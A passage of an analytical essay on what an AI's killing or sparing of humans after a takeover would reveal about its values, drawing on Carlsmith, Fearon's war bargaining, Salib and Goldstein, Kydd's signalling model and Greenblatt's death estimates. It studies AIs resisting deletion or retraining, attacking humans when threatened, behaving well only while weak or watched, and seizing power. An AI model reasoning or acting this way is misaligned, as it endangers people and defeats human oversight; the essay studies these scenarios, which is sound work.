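Human restraint can also be misleading evidence of a person's aims. One of Davidson's readers said that almost no competent human wants humanity to go extinct, so a human ruler would at least keep people alive. Another answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and even Hitler protected his inner circle. This reader thought Hitler might well have killed more than 95% of people if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred. The first reader replied that once people are fed and housed, they mostly want love, respect or fear from other humans. The second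 expected AIs to be equally satisfying company.

### A killer with good aims

Extending Davidson's argument from seizing power to killing requires an agent that would kill for the sake of something good, such as Carlsmith's utilitarian, who might kill everyone to make room for something happier. A total utilitarian wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible, and human bodies turn matter and energy into happiness very inefficiently. Taking everyone apart to build "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, would in theory produce more happiness.

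The example doesn't depend on pleasure. An agent whose whole ethics is a view about the best use of matter has a reason to replace living creatures, whether it prefers pleasure, beauty or the "Fun" that Yudkowsky would like to see fill the universe. Niceness would stop it, but a view about the best use of matter doesn't include niceness.

Real utilitarians don't behave like this, and many defend ordinary rules against killing on practical grounds. Their argument, as Carlsmith describes it, is that people who follow such rules do more good than people who calculate each case afresh. But much of the benefit comes from letting agents with different values and roughly equal power live in peace, and a successor might have no equals in power. Carlsmith warns against dismissing the practical benefits too early, since humans and AIs may have comparable power for some time, but after that they are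 an unreliable protection.

A 2026 version of the worry applies even to an AI that isn't utilitarian. People commonly justify putting themselves before animals by pointing to human intelligence, art and depth of feeling. An AI that learned its morality from people might use the same reasoning to favor beings as far above humans in these respects as humans are above animals. Such beings might be cleverer and happier, with richer art and no mental illness. If the AI thought a world of them would be vastly better than the present one, it would see every year spent looking after humanity first as a moral loss.

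An AI could replace people with something it ranked above them without hating anyone, just as engineers can plan a hydroelectric dam without counting the losses of the squirrels in the valley. Such an AI would be hard to detect in advance, because it could give sensible answers about hospital budgets or whether to save a person or a puppy. It would go wrong only when it could create something it ranked above people.

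Humans could still be an obstacle to an AI that counts all beings above some level equally, even though nothing can outrank a human on that view. The AI might put all its resources into making as many beings as possible just above the level.

On a welfare standard, well-meaning killers like these make a killing weaker evidence of bad aims, and the more common they are, the weaker it is. In the first example of Bayes' rule, 60% of AIs with bad aims killed and 10% of those with good aims did. If well-meaning killers raised the second figure to 40%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5, and a killing would raise a 50% probability of bad aims only to 60%. For the figure to reach 40%, a large share of the AIs with good aims would have to have no regard for the people already here.

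### The law-abiding paperclip lovers

Carlsmith imagines the opposite case, in which law-abiding people fill the galaxies with paperclips. These successors treat everyone well but want something worthless. He stresses that he doesn't expect misaligned AIs to be like this. He builds the example from humans, in stages, so readers can notice when they start to object.

Carlsmith imagines a liberal society much like today's with one extra group, the humans-who-like-paperclips, who appeared in the 1960s and have grown in number ever since. They are kind, cooperative and careful to obey the law, and they mainly want to spend their own money making paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their back gardens, and the rich ones own warehouses. Carlsmith doubts that ordinary liberal principles give anyone grounds to complain, since the same principles leave other people free to collect stamps,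 listen to noise music or watch bad television drunk.

Then the group starts to do very well. Its members are cleverer, more productive and better coordinated than everyone else. They make other people richer and healthier, their deals are all fair and fully informed, and their influence on politics is legitimate. But their population grows unusually fast, and they own a growing share of the capital. Analysts predict that within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined and have enormous influence over humanity's future.

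Neighbours could reasonably worry that the paperclip lovers' good conduct won't last, so Carlsmith stipulates that they will go on respecting everyone's basic rights and won't hide any suffering or slavery among the paperclips. Everyone else will have a secure place, very large by present standards, to pursue love, art or fun, but most of the future's resources will become paperclips.

Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be "a catastrophic waste of potential", even if everyone's rights were secure. But he considers this a very different sort of loss from one group killing the others and taking their property. Nobody owns the distant galaxies yet, so competing for them is more like two countries racing to settle empty land than one invading the other. Someone who prefers joy to paperclips is entitled to compete hard for those galaxies, but not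 to respond as if they were being invaded.

The paperclip lovers' neighbours could correctly conclude from decades of excellent conduct that they were safe. But that conduct would not be evidence of what the paperclip lovers would do with the galaxies, and the contents of their garages would be a better guide.

### Kind successors with unexamined aims

Bentham's Bulldog thinks an AI with ordinary human values could waste almost as much as one that makes paperclips. The blogger ranks three kinds of future. In the best, the world follows the right values. In the second, it follows a compromise between reasonable moral views, and in the third it follows no particular moral view, much as today. The blogger guesses that each is worth less than a tenth of the one above, so the third would have under 1% of the value of the best.

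The guess rests partly on how much depends on questions that philosophers haven't settled. Supporters of one theory of population ethics think that adding any happy life makes the world better, while supporters of another think that adding a life helps only if it is better than some critical level. If an AI followed the first theory and created enormous numbers of barely happy lives, a supporter of the second might think the result worse than nothing. A kind AI that adopted the moral opinions of the 2020s and never revisited them could therefore miss nearly everything of value.

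Bentham's Bulldog would judge AIs by how well they reflect, and proposes different tests for different qualities. If an AI were consistently friendly, even in important situations where it could get away with behaving worse, that would be evidence that it isn't scheming. Testing its ability at moral philosophy would require something else, such as asking professional philosophers whether it is better than the best humans. The AI would also have to stay open to changing its values, have otherwise stable preferences, and prove itself on smaller decisions, such as running a company. Good conduct is therefore necessary, but it counts towards only some of the requirements.

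The blogger also suggests that humans keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while reflective AIs decide what to do with the rest. That would keep people safe without requiring decisions about other galaxies to follow common sense.

A reader of the post on Forethought's newsletter worried that if reflective AIs concluded that human values were mistaken, they would have a reason to take control whether or not people consented. Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence of alignment before any handover, but that helps only if the AI stays aligned after it reflects. The better an AI is at discovering that people are wrong, the more people depend on it having a reason not to take control even when it disagrees with them. Without such a reason, a morally reflective AI could become the well-meaning killer.

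### Value that nobody aimed at

The argument so far has assumed that the paperclips are worthless because nobody enjoys them. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, whose 2024 essay blamed the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser for much of the pessimism about unaligned AIs, questions this assumption. He suggests that a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers might get satisfaction from its work, and compares them to a person who longs for a luxury watch. The watch itself has little moral importance, but satisfying the person matters morally, and Barnett sees no reason to treat an AI's longing for a paperclip differently.

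On this view, a successor's worth depends on its experiences and on whether its preferences are satisfied, whatever those preferences are. Barnett thinks advanced AIs are quite likely to be conscious. One reason is that octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, even though their last common ancestor was a very primitive flatworm. Another is that most theories explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that machines could share. He adds that humans are not very devoted to maximising happiness themselves. Few want to create new minds for their own sake, and most prefer to leave wild nature alone even though wild animals suffer. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of aligning AIs with human preferences might be roughly neutral.

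Barnett thinks extinction would be terrible mainly because everyone alive would die, and he supports alignment work for their sake. He doesn't conclude that killing people would be acceptable, only that their deaths might not make the far future worse.

In a comment on his 2018 post about good successors, Christiano considered an AI that wants some kind of object to exist, where the objects turn out to be conscious and have good experiences. He thought this would still produce too little value to matter, because no one would be trying to create value. In the post itself, he compared future AIs to companies as well as to children. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe maximising something like profit, and he didn't think it was obvious that this would be worth anything.

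Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that Barnett's essay mostly missed the considerations that matter to a utilitarian who cares about the scale of the future. He argued that people or AIs who set out to create good lives could get far more value from a given amount of computing than economic activity would produce as a by-product. Barnett answered that an AI that gave itself intense happiness for selfish reasons would create just as much value as an altruist who gave it to someone else. Greenblatt doubted that selfish AIs would create many others to share it. He also thought that AIs trained by current methods would be more likely to want certain outcomes in the world than certain experiences for themselves.

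Christiano and Greenblatt seem right about by-products, but their objection doesn't apply to Barnett's happy, selfish AI, because that AI aims at its own happiness. Whether a successor would be like that depends on its motives and its capacity to feel, and its killing people would be almost no evidence about either.

### Rough figures for a future without humans in charge

Barnett and Greenblatt had quantified their disagreement a few months earlier, in the comments on Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023). ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and "x-risk" is existential risk.) Greenblatt guessed that a universe run by aliens would have 50–90% of the value of one under human control, and that a universe run by AIs that had taken over would have 10–30%.

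Greenblatt viewed aliens more favorably than AIs, partly because aliens are in a similar position to humans, so he would be fairly content to swap places with them. Barnett found this bizarre because AIs learn from human data and people will try hard to align them, while neither is true of aliens. Greenblatt replied that he was talking only about AIs that had succeeded in taking over, and he called a takeover strong evidence that their makers had failed to create desirable AIs. He expected to feel better about equally ambitious AIs that didn't take over.

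Barnett did not think it was strong evidence, and he complained that "takeover" was vague, asking whether Europe took over the world in the age of imperialism. Greenblatt said he meant something like a coup or revolution by AIs, which breaks the law or subverts the normal ways of transferring power and may not involve violence. His figure is therefore a judgement about lawbreaking AIs, whether or not they kill people. He thought extinction after a takeover was unlikely, and that if it did happen, the universe's resources would not be used much worse than if people survived.

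When Greenblatt asked for numbers in return, Barnett valued aligned AIs built the next day at 100% and unaligned ones at 15%. He valued aligned AIs built a century later at 50% and unaligned ones at 25%. His figure for aligned AIs drops because he cares about people alive now, many of whom would be dead by then. Greenblatt said the two of them might have only minor disagreements about the numbers. Barnett's 15% may be close to the 10–30% range partly by luck, since his unaligned AIs need not have seized power and the two men used different baselines. Barnett said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers, and Greenblatt had spent perhaps a day on the whole question.

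### Whether aims that permit killing can be good

The best reply to this argument is that aims which permit killing may themselves be bad, at least by considered human standards. On reflection, most people would say they hope for a future in which what existing beings want is given weight, and they would not see the rule against murder as separate from that hope.

The reply has force even if one leaves out the human deaths. The hedonium builder's new minds are also made of atoms, so if it finds a slightly better design, it has the same reason to replace them as it had to replace humans. Its future might contain immense happiness, but nobody in it would have any security, and any friendship or project would last only until the builder found something that ranked higher. Many people would consider that a grave defect, though on a view that counts only welfare, it matters only if it makes the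 minds less happy.

If Bentham's Bulldog is right that a mistake in population ethics could lose nearly all the value of the future, an AI with good intentions should be very careful about acting on its current theory. An AI that killed everyone who might have pointed out a mistake would not be taking that care. Even measured by welfare, its plans would probably turn out worse than those of an equally well-meaning AI that kept people around to argue with it.

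Ambitious aims don't require anyone's death, since someone can want almost everything the hedonium builder wants and still leave people alone. Greenblatt hopes that very little of the future's resources will go to running literal humans, because he thinks other minds could have far better experiences. But he also says that all humans should be able to live for as long as they want, and in his exchange with Barnett he treats the resources this would take as trivial.

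This restores some of the link between killing and bad aims, but it doesn't show that a killer's future would be worse than every gentler successor's. A galaxy of insecure but happy minds might well be better than a galaxy of paperclips, even by the standards of people who would hate both. The comparison depends on how many gentle AIs would have aims as empty as the paperclip lovers'. Carlsmith stipulated that his paperclip lovers were kind, and nobody knows how often training would produce an AI like them.

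## The case that circumstances explain violence and peace

The explanations so far have traced an AI's conduct to something inside it, such as kindness, a rule or a theory of the good. But conduct also depends on the situation. A gentle person may shoot an intruder, and a murderer may behave well while a policeman is watching. If circumstances would push almost any AI towards violence, or almost any towards peace, its conduct would reveal little about its values.

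### Why rational parties fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war harms both sides. If they could foresee the result, they should prefer to agree on a similar settlement without fighting.

Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let p be the probability that state A wins, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. A prefers any share above p − a to war, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + b to war. So there is a range of deals that both prefer to war, as long as the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

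States miss these deals partly because each knows things the other doesn't. If both feel sure of winning, each thinks war is worth $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and hide its plans. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. The Japanese knew far more about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed Japanese claims of strength, and revealing the war plan might have ruined it.

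The other main reason is that neither side can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise not to. In the $100 example, suppose whoever strikes first wins with probability 75%. Striking first is then worth $55, and no split gives both sides that much. If surprise raised the probability only to 65%, striking first would be worth $45, and an even split would hold.

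A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose the states divide $100 every year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes everything that remains. One state has an even chance of winning now but only a 10% chance from next year. Fighting now is worth $480 to it. If it waits, it can expect at most about $170. Its rival could give it the whole $100 this year, but from next year would need to offer only about $70 in total, because a war would then be worth only that much to the weaker state. The rival would promise more now, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

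In these cases of distrust, Fearon assumes that each side knows exactly what the other wants, so the distrust comes from "the situation." He accepts that doubts about motives matter in real politics. He also thinks that the advantage of striking first rarely causes a war by itself, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. More often it narrows the range of workable deals and makes other problems harder to solve. He also considers prizes that can't be divided, which Powell (2006) later treated as another case of promises that nobody can trust.

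A war of this kind shows that both sides wanted the money, which everyone already knew, but not whether the winner will spend it on a hospital or a palace.

### Humans and AIs as the two sides

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) applies this sort of reasoning to AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ somewhat from their owners'. Under present law an AI is property. A company would rather own an AI that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so it has a strong reason to delete or retrain the second. Deletion or retraining would stop the AI from pursuing its goals, so the AI has a reason to resist. And since the police and perhaps the army would support the company, the AI has a reason to treat all of humanity as its opponent. Limited violence would be dangerous for the AI, because if it killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown, it would then face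 everyone else.

In their model, each side can either attack the other or ignore it. If both ignore each other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever an AI wants something that humans would stop it from getting, even if the AI doesn't wish anyone ill.

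Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. They don't think a bare promise not to delete AIs would work, because humans would lose out by keeping it and the AIs would expect them to break it. But both sides gain from each trade, and the gains from many years of trade could be worth more than victory. Lasting peace and mutual attack would then both be stable outcomes, but peace would leave both sides far better off.

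On this account, the same AI with the same goals might attack under one legal system and trade under another, so someone who saw only the attack would learn more about the law than about the AI.

A separate paper by Goldstein, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that both of Fearon's problems are especially likely between humans and AIs. People find it hard to measure what AIs can do or to interpret how they work, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. AIs are also likely to keep getting stronger. By Fearon's logic, this gives humans a reason to attack while they still can, and AIs a reason to expect an attack. An individual AI can also be the side losing power, if its makers plan to replace it with a newer one.

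But the payoffs in the model also depend on the AI's values. It would value a one-sided victory at 5,000 only if it would be much better off with humans out of the way. If it cared about people enough to value that victory at only 2,500, and the other payoffs stayed the same, it would prefer peace as long as humans left it alone. If it thought they would attack with probability q, attacking would be worth 1,000q + 2,500(1 − q) to it, and holding back would be worth 3,000(1 − q). Attacking would be better only if q were above one third.

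So an AI that cares about people might act just as an indifferent one would if it were frightened enough. It would do so less often, which is why violence under threat is still some evidence of bad values. Salib and Goldstein also define an attack broadly, to include permanently disempowering humans without killing them. An AI that cared about people would look for that option first, so fear explains seizing power better than it explains killing.

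### Peace without goodwill

Weakness is the simplest reason for a hostile AI to be peaceful. Salib and Goldstein call an AI low-power if humans could reliably control it no matter what it wanted. Such an AI gains nothing by attacking, because the attack would fail.

A stronger AI may gain more from law and trade than from war. Robin Hanson advises people to seek peace with AIs rather than rely entirely on giving them the right values. He compares AIs to powerful foreigners. People have tried to change foreigners' values with education and propaganda, but law, trade and treaties have done much more to keep the peace. Humans own most of the land on Earth, and if AIs respected that ownership, people could live by renting or selling some of it to them.

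Salib and Goldstein think that trade could continue long after AIs had become better than people at every job. For example, an AI whose goal was to find ever more prime numbers would always have a use for more computing power. Even if it could maintain its own server racks better than any human, doing so would take computing power away from finding primes. It might do better to pay people well to look after the racks. This arrangement could fail if the AI were short of something that humans need to survive, such as energy, because feeding the workers might then cost more than their work was worth.

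An AI might also respect human property to protect its own. A legal system that let the strong rob the weak would threaten any AI that expected stronger ones to appear later. But AIs might write laws that protected only one another. Even if the laws did protect humans, lawful trade would suit AIs with almost any ultimate aims, so it would reveal little about their values.

A third reason is that the AI may think someone is watching. Developers test AIs in staged situations, and some current models notice. A cautious AI that seemed to have won might wonder whether the victory was another test, or whether its world was a simulation. It might then keep behaving well for a long time after no one on Earth could punish it.

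In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) extends this idea to a "cosmic host", the beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. They might be the people running a simulation, civilisations that span galaxies, other superintelligences or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists and may support norms much as countries support international law.

The host could influence an AI even in a place it couldn't reach. It might predict how the AI would behave and treat the things the AI cared about accordingly in places it did control. The AI might also meet members of the host later and want a good reputation with them. Bostrom suggests that the host may care less about which goals a new AI has than about how cooperative it is. An AI with peculiar goals could then keep some resources to pursue those goals, provided it behaved well.

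Bostrom separates prudential reasons for obeying such norms from moral ones. He expects superintelligences to follow the prudential reasons because they would understand their own interests, but following the moral reasons might require moral motives. Restraint that was only prudent might not last, since Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation might no longer have. No one knows whether the host's norms, if there are any, would protect people from an AI on their own planet.

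### When a peaceful act is informative

Since so many motives can lead to peace, observers need to know when a hostile AI would have to give up too much to imitate it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied a similar problem between states in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Two states that both want peace may still arm against each other because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. Kydd found that they can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. He discussed the strategies Mikhail Gorbachev used to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

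*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes Kydd's model as a two-round game with less at stake in the first round. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. At full stakes, a benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 for exploiting a player who cooperates. For a hostile player, those two payoffs are reversed. A player of either type who cooperates and is exploited gets −1, and if neither cooperates, both get 0.

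Suppose each player thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign, and the first round is worth half as much as the second. Suppose also that benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones don't. A hostile player that doesn't cooperate expects 0.2 from exploiting a benign opponent in the first round and nothing in the second, because the opponent then knows it is hostile. If it pretends to be benign, it expects to lose 0.3 in the first round, mostly to other hostile players, and gain 0.4 by betraying a trusting opponent in the second. The total is only 0.1, so it does better by not pretending. A benign player expects 0.2 from cooperating and 0.1 from not cooperating, so it cooperates, and anyone who sees it cooperate can be confident that it is benign.

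If the first round is worth only 30% as much as the second, a hostile player expects 0.22 from pretending to be benign and 0.12 from exploiting immediately. Hostile players will then sometimes cooperate, which makes cooperation weaker evidence that a player is benign. If the first round is worth 80% as much, a benign player expects only 0.08 from cooperating and 0.16 from not cooperating, so it won't cooperate. With these payoffs and this level of trust, cooperation clearly separates the two types only if the first round is worth between 40% and about 67% as much as the second.

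An AI that is still gaining power is like a player in the first round of a game, when the stakes are very low. It gives up little by handling a company's accounts honestly if honesty may later bring it control of an army. An AI with very bad intentions could therefore behave well on small matters for years. Stronger evidence of its intentions would be that it left humans able to switch it off when it could safely have removed the switch. A hostile AI would risk everything by doing that, much more than an AI that was content to be corrected.

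When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, cooperation built trust best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's model predicts. But the players cooperated less than it predicts, and even the most credible signals left them with considerable doubt. Low initial trust also made reassurance harder, although in theory the first-round stakes only need to be smaller when trust is low. So people might keep distrusting an AI that had given them good evidence of its intentions, which would give even a well-meaning AI more reason to fear them.

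### The same act at three levels of power

The first worked example of Bayes' rule used one pair of probabilities for killing, 0.6 under bad aims and 0.1 under good ones. If circumstances matter, each situation needs its own pair. The figures below are still invented, and the probability of bad aims again starts at 50%.

| The AI's situation | Probability of killing if aims are bad | Probability of killing if aims are good | Likelihood ratio | Probability of bad aims after killing | Probability of bad aims after peace |
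|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot yet win | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 83% | 49% |
| Threatened, and able to fight | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% | 25% |
| Secure and unobserved | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 92% | 30% |

An AI that cannot yet win stays peaceful with probability 0.95 if its aims are bad and 0.99 if they are good. Its peacefulness is therefore weak evidence about its aims, lowering the probability that they are bad by only one percentage point. Killing would be fairly strong evidence of bad aims, but only about 3% of such AIs would kill.

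A threatened AI is only twice as likely to kill if its aims are bad as if they are good. Restraint is more informative here than in the other two situations, because the AI risks its existence by holding back. This agrees with Kydd's result, but it assumes that the AI could have fought and knew it.

Killing most strongly suggests bad aims when the AI is secure and unobserved, because self-defence can't explain it. The probability that an AI with good aims would kill therefore falls from 0.1 in the original example to 0.05. The remaining 0.05 covers mistakes and well-meaning killers like the hedonium builder. Someone who thinks such killers are common would use a higher number.

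Observers may not know which situation the AI was in. If they think a killer was equally likely to have been threatened or secure, they should average the probabilities in those two rows, which gives a ratio of about 3 and a 76% chance of bad aims. A killer would have a strong reason to claim self-defence, and observers might find the claim hard to check because the AI's fears would depend on what it believed about human plans.

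An AI's situation can also be evidence about its values. Humans are more likely to threaten an AI they have caught lying or breaking out of its computer. Suppose half of AIs have bad aims, and humans threaten 60% of those and 20% of the rest. Then 75% of the threatened AIs have bad aims before any violence. If threatened AIs with bad aims are twice as likely to kill as those with good ones, a killing raises the figure to 86%. Someone who excuses the killing because humans had threatened the AI should also ask why they threatened it.

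### Killing after the danger has passed

The argument from circumstances is much weaker for a successor that has already won. Fearon's gunslingers couldn't trust each other because they had no sheriff, but an AI that controls everything can enforce any deal it makes with humans. It doesn't have to rely on their promises, because it can take away their weapons and large computers. It is also unlikely to misjudge their strength, since it can inspect whatever they have.

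Salib and Goldstein accept that their reasons for peace don't apply to a sufficiently powerful AI, which could attack with almost no losses or risk and would gain nothing from trade. They conclude that if the first AIs considered for legal rights were this powerful, "We are dead either way." But that follows only if the AI places no value on human lives.

Some excuses for killing would remain. The AI might not be sure that its victory was complete. It might also fear, as Soares suggested, that humans would build a rival, but it could prevent that by controlling computer chip factories, without killing the people who once worked in them. Christiano's worry about war between AIs is a better excuse, because the AI might still be fighting other AIs after beating humans.

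Power might also pass to an AI so gradually that there was no clear date of victory. Observers would then have to judge each killing by what the AI could have done instead at the time. They might learn little about its values from the deaths of soldiers and engineers during a struggle for control. But if the AI had disarmed everyone and defeated its rivals, and began killing farmers a decade later, fear would no longer be a plausible explanation.

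## What it would cost an AI to spare humans and wait

An AI that has already won and still kills people must expect to gain something by it, unless it hates them or has made a mistake. A driver who runs someone over to save ten seconds reveals more about his values than one who does it while rushing a dying child to hospital. A driver who gives up ten seconds to avoid hitting someone reveals almost nothing, since nearly anyone would do the same. Similarly, the less an AI would lose by sparing humans, the more we learn about its values if it kills them and the less we learn if it spares them.

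### The price in galaxies

In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons why people might die in an AI takeover. Killing them might help the AI take power or keep it, and failed takeover attempts might kill many more. Once the AI had won, its industry might kill people as a side effect, by boiling the oceans, stripping the biosphere for energy and materials, or taking the planet apart. Or the AI might want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that it amounted to killing them.

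Greenblatt estimates what an AI would lose by keeping its industry from killing people as a side effect. It would have to hold back its most destructive projects until it had moved people into shelters. He thinks this would probably slow its growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. The loss might be a trillionth if it scanned people's brains and kept them only as software, although Greenblatt counts that as death for anyone who would object to it on reflection. In the comments on Redwood's notes, he guessed that leaving Earth intact and doing more of the growth in space would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one.

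The longer an AI waits to leave Earth, the fewer resources it can reach, because the universe is expanding. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that anything leaving Earth, even at the speed of light, could only ever affect a sphere containing about 20 billion galaxies. The expansion is accelerating, so about three of those galaxies slip out of reach every year, and the sphere loses roughly one part in 5 billion of its volume. A month's delay therefore puts about one part in 60 billion out of reach, and a three-year delay about one part in 1.7 billion, which agrees with Greenblatt's estimate. The proportions hardly change for ships that travel at only a few per cent of the speed of light. They depend on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on it.

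In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) calculates that an AI enclosing the Sun in solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for Earth. That is the same fraction as $77 out of the $170 billion Bernard Arnault had. An AI that was going to settle other galaxies would lose far less from the gap than from a day's delay, because the Sun is one of at least a billion trillion stars it could reach.

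Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on how much an AI would give up by sparing humans. He expects Arnault to refuse because people don't give even small sums to goals they have no interest in. An AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system, since 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth. But if it didn't care about them, it would take the extra sunlight, however little it was. Yudkowsky seems right that an AI won't make even a small sacrifice for humans without a motive, so the main dispute is about how likely an AI is to have one.

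### Greenblatt's odds

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. It might care about them slightly, or someone else might give it something in return for sparing them. The other party could be aliens the AI meets later, or even a civilisation it never meets, if each side can predict the other well enough to act as though they had made a deal (acausal trade).

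Greenblatt gives about a 20% chance that a small motive to spare humans wouldn't be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of what it wanted. Several AIs might be in an industrial race that they couldn't agree to stop, so any AI that paused to protect people would lose much of its share. Or the AI might make a mistake, or never get round to saving them. He points out that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny, easily met priorities unrelated to their other work, though he thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better at it.

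That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt also gives a 30% chance of a large motive, meaning the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on it, which would probably overcome most of these obstacles. After allowing for AIs that don't want to grow quickly, he puts the chance that industry kills a large fraction of people at 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

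Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want people dead, but that this possibility adds about an 8% chance of mass death and a 4% chance of extinction. If industry doesn't wipe people out, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of them on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. Altogether, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction. In the remaining cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so on average about half of everyone alive would be killed.

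Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes". A reader who shared many of his intuitions gave at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little. This reader allowed 1% for preferences that came from training, 1% for acausal trade with versions of humanity that had built safe AIs, and 5–10% for deals with aliens. The reader thought that making an AI care about actual humans would take so much success at alignment that the AI probably wouldn't have taken over, and that a near miss would more likely produce an AI that ran crude simulations of humans praising it all day.

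Greenblatt later became somewhat less hopeful. In the later discussion of Redwood's notes, he gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough in its own right to use a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide the motive, if the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. He also raised his estimates of the harm, to about 35% for industry killing more than half of all people and about 25% for something close to extinction.

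If trade is the more likely motive, sparing humans is weak evidence of kindness. Suppose an AI has a 35% chance of caring about people and, independently, a 75% chance of having a trade to gain from. If it has either motive or both, it spares people 80% of the time; otherwise it never does. (Greenblatt agrees that the two motives are correlated, so this is only a rough guide.) Then 67% of AIs spare people, and about 90% of those have a trade to gain from. Seeing an AI spare people raises the chance that it cares about them from 35% to 42%. Seeing it kill them lowers the chance to 21%, or to zero if the observer can rule out impatience, races and mistakes.

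How the AI preserves people might help show whether it spared them out of kindness or to sell them. One reader argued that an AI expecting to sell humans would want to store them as files, because stored copies would appeal to more kinds of buyer, including collectors who don't care about human freedom. Greenblatt thought that buyers who cared about humans would mostly want to give people what they want, which for many means staying physically alive. If the reader is right, stored minds would suggest that the AI planned to sell them, while a living population free to refuse the AI's plans for it would be better evidence of kindness.

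### A trillionth part of kindness

Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued about how likely an AI is to be kind in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano thought that Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90% sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to what weaker beings want, and he found this far too confident. He had pointed out elsewhere that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend much more than that on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He put humanity's kindness to weaker beings at well over a millionth. Since humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has seen, he asked why AIs should be a million times less kind.

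Christiano argues that minds formed by evolution or training tend to have many messy preferences. A preference that uses only a trillionth of a mind's resources barely interferes with its other goals, so there is hardly any pressure to remove it. Whether an AI has a little kindness then depends on accidents of how its mind forms, which nobody can predict with much confidence. Evolution made humans kind without trying to, so an AI could also end up slightly kind even if, as some people object, nobody knows how to align it.

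As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky replied that human kindness came from a long list of such accidents. For example, people needed to trade favours, were not clever enough to keep exact track of them, and used empathy to understand one another. On this view, aliens had perhaps a 5% chance of becoming kind by a similar route, and AIs had almost none. Christiano thought a long list made kindness in AIs more likely, because it suggested that many different things can make a mind kinder. AIs have some such influences of their own, since they learn to imitate people and developers reward them for treating people well.

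Christiano found one argument on Yudkowsky's side compelling. Evolution shaped human motives when people weren't smart enough to work out exactly when kindness benefited them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. But training would remove an AI's kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage there. Christiano agreed that kindness would eventually disappear if developers trained AIs for a long time on tasks where it was a serious handicap.

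Soares mostly had a different objection. He accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on humans in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that even people are kind in the sense Christiano meant, because they can easily set aside a small wish to help in favor of a similar wish they like better. For example, Soares might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could instead satisfy them in a way that led the fish to grow into beings who understood friendship.

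*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the same objection at greater length. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of the larvae that eat other animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to alter humans too. An AI that wanted free people to get what they want might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might instead hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

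Christiano replied that kindness ordinarily involves finding out what the other party thinks of the help. If people were trying to help some creatures who hated the plan, they would normally try a different one. They wouldn't need a theory of the creatures' deepest values to see that the creatures didn't want to be murdered.

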